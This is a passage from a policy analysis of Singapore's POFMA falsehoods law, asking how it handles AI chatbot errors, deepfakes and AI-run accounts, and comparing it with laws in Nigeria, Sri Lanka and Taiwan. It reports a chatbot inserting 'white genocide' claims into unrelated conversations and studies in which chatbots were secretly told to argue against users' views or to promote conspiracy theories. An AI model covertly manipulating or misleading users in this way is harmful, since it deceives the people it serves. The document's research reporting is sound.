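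The Act's criminal offences are poorly suited to honest errors. Suki, writing as a law student at Singapore Management University, argues that a hacker who alters a generative AI system commits the offence of altering a bot to spread falsehoods. That seems right, but the offence requires an intention to communicate a falsehood, and a company whose model makes a mistake has no such intention.

Singapore's government told Parliament on 7 May 2026 that its misinformation laws cover harms from AI output (MDDI, 2026), although it was still studying whether there were gaps in accountability.

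Even if the provider must obey a correction order, a notice in the conversation reaches only one person, who may already have acted on the answer. IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* describe a user who replaced table salt with sodium bromide on a chatbot's advice and ended up in hospital. A minister would not normally hear of such an answer until after it had caused harm.

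A minister could go further and require a notice beside every substantially similar statement that the company communicates in Singapore. The company would then in effect have to run a filter on all its answers about hospital bookings. It could appeal on the ground that this is technically impossible. If it made a convincing initial case, the judge could suspend the order during the appeal. The Act does not allow suspension on any other ground.

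An order like that makes more sense against a chatbot that keeps repeating a falsehood. In May 2025, X's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). One order to the company could have covered every such conversation in Singapore.

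### One case a month

Ministers used the Act in 92 cases between its first use in November 2019 and July 2026, or just over one a month. They can work faster, as in 2020, when they issued 65 orders. But each case needs a minister's decision and a written explanation of why the statement is false, and officials must then check whether the recipient has complied.

There appears to be no reliable count of AI-written falsehoods or AI-run accounts for comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles since propagandists started using generative AI, but this is evidence from only one site.

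Chatbot errors are easier to measure. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an American study that put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were outdated or wrong about one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in 10. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) reports that a separate review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides found error rates as high as 48%.

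The company NewsGuard tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are circulating online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported a rate of 18% in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a somewhat lower rate, more than 28%, by January 2026. These tests use claims already known to be false, so the rate for ordinary questions should be much lower. When NPR and NewsGuard tried 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda in 2026, the chatbots did well, though some AI summaries in search results were less reliable.

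In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) audited 10 chatbots in seven languages and found that the chatbots repeated a false claim or failed to answer more than half the time in Chinese and Russian. A Singaporean who asks in Mandarin may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks in English.

If Singaporeans asked chatbots 10,000 questions about voting during an election campaign and the American rate applied, about 590 answers could mislead a voter. At their past rate, ministers would need more than 40 years to deal with that many separate cases. Most would not need an order, and if a chatbot gave everyone the same wrong closing time for polls, one message to the company might fix it. But someone would have to notice the error first, and POFMA provides no way to sample private answers.

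### What a warning can undo

Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports that deepfakes can be as persuasive as real footage and that most Americans failed to recognise them. Visible and audible flaws lower a video's credibility, according to *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), but viewers will lose these cues as the technology improves.

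A warning reduces a deepfake's influence without removing it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed Americans a fake video of a fictional official admitting that he took a bribe. In their second experiment, 87% of people who saw it without a warning judged him guilty because of the video. Among those told beforehand that it was a deepfake, 47% did, compared with 10% of a group who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise. Even among people who accepted that the video was fake, 45% relied on it.

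The groups in that experiment had fewer than 50 people each. The official was also fictional, so some participants may have treated the clip as part of the story. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments with 1,250 British adults each, using a fake witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run. The warning again worked only partly. About half of the video's effect remained even when the researchers added a voiceover that described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions.

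In these experiments the warning came before the video, but a POFMA notice often reaches people after they have watched. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study closer to that situation, with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. A fact-check shown straight after a fake speech made people less likely to believe it was real but did not repair their opinion of the politician. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week, and POFMA orders take more than six days to arrive on average.

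This suggests that a notice on the invented hospital video would be fairly good at convincing people they can still go to hospital. It would do less for the minister's reputation, which might recover by itself. The study used crude fakes that contradicted what voters knew about the politicians, so a subtler fake could do more lasting harm.

Warnings can also make people doubt genuine videos. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the deepfake warning on a genuine video of the confession, the share of viewers who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. If a minister wrongly called a real recording fake, some viewers would probably believe the minister.

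Conversations with chatbots can change beliefs too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. A second conversation that rebutted each false claim more than reversed the increase, leaving belief 5.8 points below where it began. A correction notice with a link to a government page is much less thorough and would probably achieve less.

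That model was following instructions to persuade. A chatbot in ordinary use has fewer chances to change people's minds. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot and, for one group, secretly told it to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one openly persuasive conversation. Although the researchers tried to steer people towards economic topics, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy.

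This is reassuring about quiet manipulation of political opinion, but it is less relevant to the hospital answer, because that user raised the subject and wanted to know what to do.

The experiments also don't test AI-generated content posted by the thousand accounts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models differ in how persuasive they are in conversation, but warned that flooding social media with AI-generated content might have similar effects on a much larger scale. If so, a correction notice on a few of the posts would do little.

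### Labels, fast removal, crowd notes and testing

Other governments and companies rely on different remedies, and each suits some of the cases better than others.

| Remedy | Deepfake by a blogger | A thousand accounts | One chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and provenance marks | Useful if the mark survives | Weak for short text | Little use, since the user knows a machine wrote it |
| Removal within hours | Strong once officials act | Officials must find every version | Nothing public to remove |
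| Crowd-written notes | Useful if raters agree | Too slow, one post at a time | Nobody else sees the answer |
| Testing before release | Can stop some tools from faking real people | Limited | Best of the four |

The European Union's AI Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission later proposed giving companies with generators already on the market more time to meet a related duty to add marks that software can read.

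A blogger who wants to deceive people will not volunteer a label, so marks added by the AI tool matter more than disclosure. These marks work only if the tool adds them, the file keeps them and the platform shows them to viewers. Clark and Lewandowsky's results apply here too, since their warning was a label of this kind. Labels on text do even less. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that, in an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, policy messages were just as persuasive with an "AI-generated" label as with a label crediting a human expert. That is reasonable, because AI can write true sentences and the label does not show whether a claim is true.

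In February 2026, India cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three. Removal would help against the blogger's video because it stops new people from seeing it, which a notice does not do. But most of the delay under POFMA occurs before an order is issued, while ministers decide, and the orders already come with short deadlines, such as the six hours East Asia Forum received. A three-hour rule would not shorten the ministers' part, and it leaves a platform little time to question a bad order.

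Crowd-written notes take the decision to correct a post away from the government. On X, volunteers propose notes on posts, and the platform publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. A note on the hospital video could easily win that agreement, since anyone can check with a hospital. Notes on a minister's motives often would not, a useful restraint that POFMA lacks. The method needs a large pool of active raters, and Singapore, with six million people and few political users on X, may not have one.

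Developers can test a chatbot before the public uses it. Costello and colleagues found that instructing standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. The model's built-in safeguards had made almost no difference, but the newer GPT-5.2 nearly always refused to argue for the conspiracy. Companies can therefore do a good deal about the problem, and tests can show whether they have. A developer could use the methods in IMDA's starter kit to check a chatbot's answers to hospital questions in all four official languages, and repeat the test after each update. But a fixed set of questions would not catch a rumour that had just started, and people who run fake accounts can choose a model that nobody has tested.

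### An official list of right answers

The remedy that works best for chatbots could also give the state more influence than a correction order does. IMDA's planned benchmarks on Singapore facts and illegal content are voluntary, and the starter kit's examples do not include falsehoods under POFMA. If a later version included them, with the government's corrections as the answers, and public agencies bought only chatbots with high scores, the government's account could appear in millions of private conversations.

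A correction direction at least identifies the disputed statement. The regulations require it to explain why the statement is false, and the recipient can appeal. If a model learns to avoid a subject because of an official test, nobody receives an order, so nobody has a right to appeal. Users would see an answer or a refusal with no sign that the test had shaped it.

The findings of Velez and colleagues suggest that such influence might be weak on broad political opinions, at least over eight weeks. The worry is greater for factual questions that people ask a chatbot directly, because few will check the answer elsewhere. For example, the correction order to Kokila Annamalai partly concerned whether the state bears the burden of proof in drug trafficking cases. The official answer is that it does, but a fuller answer would add that the law presumes trafficking once the amount is large enough.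 A benchmark that accepted only the official answer would penalise the fuller one.

IMDA could accept any answer that reports the government's position accurately and adds well-sourced criticism. It could also publish the questions and let outsiders challenge them before a panel that does not answer to the minister concerned. Developers would still know which answers the government prefers, but journalists and researchers could see this too.

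## What other countries have taken from Singapore

Lawmakers drew on POFMA's text most clearly in Nigeria and Sri Lanka. Nigeria's Senate never passed its bill. Sri Lanka passed its Act, but the president has said that his government will not enforce it in its present form. Singapore's AI guides have spread further, mostly because a government can endorse them without changing what anyone has to do.

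### Nigeria's internet falsehoods bill

A bill to control internet falsehoods passed its second reading in Nigeria's Senate on 20 November 2019, seven weeks after POFMA took effect, according to Global Voices. The sponsor, Senator Mohammed Sani Musa, told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) that online controls in Singapore, Britain, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates had guided him. CPJ's *‘An attempt to gag the media’* (2020) found wording in the bill that was strikingly similar to Singapore's. The news site TheCable compared the 35-page bill with the 67-page Singapore Act, and its article *Nigeria’s ‘social media bill’ is a ‘replica’ of Singapore’s act* concluded that Musa had only changed some of the terms.

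The text of the Nigerian National Assembly's *Protection from Internet Falsehoods and Manipulation and Other Related Matters Bill 2019* (2019) supports that conclusion. It replaces POFMA's "communication" with "transmission" and "direction" with "regulation", apparently by search and replace, since the list of exempt businesses includes a "teletransmission service". One clause refers readers to "Clause 19" for applications to cancel an order, which is the correct number in POFMA but should be clause 15 in the bill. An internet provider that ignores a blocking order faces a fine of up to 10 million naira a day, but the total is capped at 5 million.

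The table compares the bill and Sri Lanka's later Act with the original.

| | POFMA | Nigerian bill | Sri Lankan Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | A minister | A court, which tells law enforcement to act | A five-member commission or a magistrate |
| Correction notices | The main remedy | Yes | No |
| Orders to stop or block a statement | Yes, but unused by July 2026 | Yes | The main remedy |
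| When a judge can cancel an order | On three grounds, excluding the public interest | On the same three grounds | If a magistrate's order is not "reasonable and proper" |
| Longest prison term for a harmful falsehood that threatens security | 5 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| Longest prison term for an author who ignores an order | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years, for a magistrate's order |

The biggest change in the Nigerian text is the court's role. Before a person has to post a correction, a judge must see "overwhelming evidence" that the order is in the public interest, a much higher standard than a minister's opinion. But Global Voices described a version in which the police held the power to block. The court seems to have been added late, because a recipient must still ask law enforcement to cancel the order before going to the High Court, even though a court told law enforcement to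 issue it.

The contents of Musa's bill also omit POFMA's powers to restrict fake accounts, although detecting "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" is still among the bill's aims. They leave out the officials who replace ministers during an election as well. That second omission matters less if a judge decides, but under the police version, the sitting government's police could have acted against claims by or about its opponents in the middle of a campaign.

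At a public hearing in Abuja in March 2020, an army representative welcomed the bill, but the Nigerian Union of Journalists was "totally opposed". TechCabal's *Nigeria’s Social Media Bill suffers its biggest defeat yet* (2020) described Musa as almost alone in defending it. He told CPJ that he would accept amendments or even drop it. The Senate planned a third reading for April, but the National Assembly closed on 24 March because of the pandemic. Almost a year after the hearing, a campaign group complained that the Senate had neither reported on the bill nor formally killed it, according to AIT's *Social Media Bill*. There appears to have been no later vote.

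The journalists CPJ interviewed feared prison more than correction notices. Chris Kehinde Nwandu, who heads a guild of bloggers, had already spent about two weeks in jail over information he published. Nigerian police had also used a 2015 cybercrime law to arrest journalists who criticised officials. In Singapore, few of the writers Kai Xiang Teo interviewed worried about going to prison. Given the police's record in Nigeria, the same statutory wording would have been a much greater threat in that country.

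### Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act

Sri Lanka's government published its Online Safety Bill in September 2023. *Sri Lanka’s new Bill on Online Safety* (2023), by the Colombo policy research group LIRNEasia, found that many provisions appeared to follow POFMA but that the offences went much further, extending to insults to religion, contempt of court, rioting and mutiny. It also noted that Singapore had held public hearings before passing its law, and called for Sri Lanka to do the same. Parliament approved the Bill in January 2024 by 108 votes to 62.

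Sri Lanka's *Online Safety Act, No. 9 of 2024* (Parliament of Sri Lanka, 2024) leaves out the correction direction, the measure Singapore uses most. The Online Safety Commission can give a person 24 hours to stop a "prohibited statement" from circulating. If the person refuses, the commission tells the internet provider or platform to block or remove the statement, again within 24 hours, and can then go to a magistrate. The closest equivalent to a correction is the commission's power to have publishers give people harmed by a statement a chance to respond. The commission can also run a website to tell the public which statements are false.

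Sri Lanka copied the types of order that Singapore's ministers have never issued and left out the type they rely on. Singapore usually defends its law by pointing out that the disputed post stays up, but that defence does not work for the Sri Lankan Act.

Some of the other changes give more protection than POFMA. The president needs the Constitutional Council's approval to appoint the commissioners, whereas the 2023 Bill would have let the president appoint them alone. The commission must hear the accused person during its investigation. The Bill defined a false statement as one the speaker knew or believed to be untrue, so it would not have covered an honest mistake, which can draw an order in Singapore. A site becomes a declared online location only after a magistrate has made final orders about three statements on it, while in Singapore three orders from ministers are enough.

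A person who disagrees with a notice from Sri Lanka's Online Safety Commission can argue the case before a magistrate only by ignoring the notice and waiting for the commission to apply for an order. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Global Lessons for Rethinking Sri Lanka’s Online Safety Act* (2025) criticizes the lack of a structured appeal for people whose posts or accounts the commission restricts. It also reports the Human Rights Commission's finding that Parliament did not make all the changes to the bill that the Supreme Court had required.

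Vikum Liyanage, the head of Sri Lanka's army, was an early user of the country's Online Safety Act. In May 2024 he took legal action over a social media post that accused him of war crimes and corruption, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lanka's controversial Online Safety Bill goes to parliament again*. Officials and members of parliament have also invoked the Act against "false information" and "defamatory and derogatory statements", according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Online Safety Act Submission* (2025). These cases resemble those that critics of POFMA describe, in which officials act against their own accusers, though the general had to take his case to someone else, while ministers can issue POFMA orders themselves.

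Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act has been under revision for most of its existence. In July 2024 the government that passed it proposed modest changes in Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Online Safety (Amendment) Bill* (2024), such as requiring the Constitutional Council's approval before the president could suspend a commissioner. Anura Kumara Dissanayake, whose side had opposed the Act, won the presidency that September. In April 2025 an MP, Ravi Karunanayake, published a private bill to repeal the Act, Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Online Safety (Repeal) Bill* (2025). Parliament sent that bill to committee after its second reading on 23 June 2026, according to Verité Research's *Parliament for Breakfast* (2026). The same week, Dissanayake told Parliament that the government was preparing a version of the Act that would protect free expression, according to Citizen News' *President Announces Plans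 to Revise Online Safety Act*.

The replacement for Sri Lanka's current Act may draw less on POFMA. A deputy media minister told the Sunday Morning newspaper that the Act had gaps on gender-based harassment, hate speech, bullying and threats, according to Sri Lanka Brief. Singapore's Online Safety Commission handles several of these harms.

### Who has endorsed the AI guides and who uses them

Other governments have also copied Singapore's AI guidance closely, with Singapore's encouragement. In February 2024, ASEAN's digital ministers met in Singapore and endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics that covers the same four areas as Singapore's 2020 framework. The guide's 2025 supplement on generative AI follows the nine dimensions of Singapore's 2024 generative AI framework. Singapore leads the ASEAN working group on AI governance, according to TechNode Global.

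The guide is voluntary, so endorsing it committed the members to very little. Vietnam endorsed it and then passed a binding AI law in December 2025. Governments in the region can use Singapore's terms and still reject its view that legislation should wait.

| Product | Who has endorsed or joined it | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN guide and supplement | ASEAN's member states | No public count of companies that follow them |
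| AI Playbook for Small States (2024) | Singapore and Rwanda led the work, with contributions from other small states | No public record of policies based on it |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | More than 100 participants from 11 countries | Researchers can cite it, but it asks nothing of governments |
| Testing methods for generative AI | Countries working on a proposed ISO standard | None yet, as the standard is unfinished |
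| AI Verify, Project Moonshot and the sandbox | Foundation members in several countries | Tests of 30 applications from 12 countries or territories |

The playbook came out of the Digital Forum of Small States, a branch of a United Nations group that Singapore founded in 1992. The playbook collects members' experience of AI policy, which should help ministries with few people working on the subject.

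The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that scientists, companies and officials drew up after a meeting in April 2025. It covers assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and controlling them once they are in use. American and Chinese researchers took part, and Singapore may have been an easier place for them to meet than Washington or Beijing. Bringing them together was a diplomatic achievement, but the document does not promote AI Verify or its approach of letting companies test themselves.

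The ISO work could have the widest influence abroad. If ISO adopts the standard, companies that have never heard of AI Verify may test their chatbots with methods that Singapore helped write. For now, the best evidence of foreign use is the companies abroad that joined the pilot and the sandbox. Others may be using the open-source tools without saying so publicly. No foreign government appears to require companies to use the tools.

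### What each half needs in order to work

POFMA depends on officials who can publish a detailed, credible reply within days, and on companies that choose to comply rather than leave, as the large platforms in Singapore have done. Sri Lanka had much less leverage over such companies. Before its law passed, the Asia Internet Coalition, whose members include Apple, Google, Meta and X, called the plan "unworkable" and warned that it would hurt foreign investment, according to The News International's *Sri Lanka passes tough social media law*.

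POFMA has also survived in court and never faced a change of government. In Sri Lanka, the Supreme Court required changes to the Bill, and the side that opposed the Act won the presidency within eight months of its passage. Politicians who expect to lose office have good reason to consider how their opponents would use a power to declare statements false. The People's Action Party has never had to plan for losing office, which makes the law stable but removes one of the usual restraints on it.

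Few other small states have all of these conditions. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several large platforms, but it has coalition governments, courts that can strike down legislation, and EU law that overrides its own. The United Arab Emirates has regional technology offices and no elected opposition, but it already punishes online speech more harshly than POFMA does and would gain little from a law built around correction notices. Rwanda has a dominant party and an ambitious digital ministry, but a platform would lose little by ignoring its government.

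Adopting Singapore's AI testing toolkits depends less on politics than adopting its falsehoods law does, and more on the market. A ministry can download the software for free, but it needs staff who can interpret the results and companies that see a benefit in being tested. Firms join Singapore's sandbox partly to find customers there and in the region. A poor country with a small market cannot offer that, so its most practical first step is to ask for test reports when it buys software for its own hospitals or tax office.

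### Taiwan's different answer to falsehoods

Taiwan, which has about 23 million people and is under constant pressure from China, faces a problem with false information at least as serious as the one Singapore's select committee described. Its government has no general power to make a critic publish a correction. Since about 2018 it has instead expected ministries to answer false reports themselves within hours, in short posts that people can read on a phone and forward. When a rumour claimed that the government would fine people for perming and dyeing their hair in the same week, Premier Su Tseng-chang, who is bald, replied with the facts and a photograph of himself as a young man with a full head of hair.

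Independent groups also do much of the fact-checking in Taiwan. The Taiwan FactCheck Center, founded in 2018 by two civil society organisations, accepts no money from the government or political parties. Cofacts, a volunteer project, lets people forward suspicious messages from the chat app LINE to a bot and receive volunteers' assessments. Because recipients submit the messages themselves, Cofacts can assess rumours from private chats, which officials rarely see.

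Taiwanese ministries reply to falsehoods under their own names, so readers know who is speaking, and nobody needs a lawyer to contest a reply. But a rebuttal posted elsewhere may never reach the people who saw the falsehood, a problem POFMA's notices were meant to solve.

Taiwan does use some coercion. Police can take people to court for spreading rumours that disturb public order, and a judge can impose a fine or up to three days' detention. In 2022 the communications regulator proposed letting agencies ask a court to restrict unlawful content on platforms, but it shelved the draft after a public outcry. Even that plan would have involved a judge, whereas POFMA cases reach a judge only on appeal.

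Taiwan amended its laws in 2023 to deal with election deepfakes. A candidate can ask the police to examine a suspected fake, and if they find signs of manipulation, the candidate can require platforms to take it down within two days. Making or spreading such a fake to affect the result carries up to seven years in prison, compared with a maximum of 12 months in Singapore. The police examination helps guard against candidates who call genuine recordings fake, but the two-day deadline is long for a fake that appears just before a vote.

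Both countries' laws protect only candidates. On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, a fake audio clip seemed to capture Terry Gou, a businessman who had left the race two months earlier, endorsing another candidate. Microsoft's security researchers attributed it to a Chinese group and reported that YouTube acted before many people had heard it. Because Gou was no longer a candidate, the response depended on the platform's own rules, as it did with the videos of Singapore's prime minister two years later.

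Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing strongly opposed, won that election. His win suggests that interference did not decide the result, but it cannot show how much the rebuttals and fact-checkers contributed. No study appears to compare Taiwan's methods with POFMA's notices on similar rumours. Taiwan's approach also needs things that are hard to copy, including experienced volunteers, a competitive press and ministers willing to lose some arguments in public.

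### Whether the two halves are one model

The record of borrowing suggests that the falsehoods law and the AI testing toolkits can be adopted separately. Musa and Sri Lanka's drafters took the speech powers without any AI testing, and ASEAN adopted the AI guidance without asking its members to pass a law like POFMA. The AI Verify software does not require a minister who can order corrections, and a company can run a fairness test on a loan model in a country with no falsehoods law.

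The best argument for treating the falsehoods law (POFMA) and the AI testing toolkits as one model is that companies may cooperate with Singapore's voluntary programmes because they know the government can legislate quickly if they don't. This may be true of large platforms, which have seen POFMA in operation. It doesn't explain why companies elsewhere joined the pilot, since Singapore's Parliament could do little to them and they joined for testing methods, publicity or customers.

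A state that wants Singapore's AI tests without its speech powers should still read the test questions. Singapore's planned benchmark for undesirable content in ASEAN covers countries with very different speech laws, so a government that required a good score on it could adopt its neighbours' limits on speech without passing a law. It can avoid this by using the tests for accuracy, bias and data leakage and writing its own questions about harmful content, in public and guided by its own courts' rulings.
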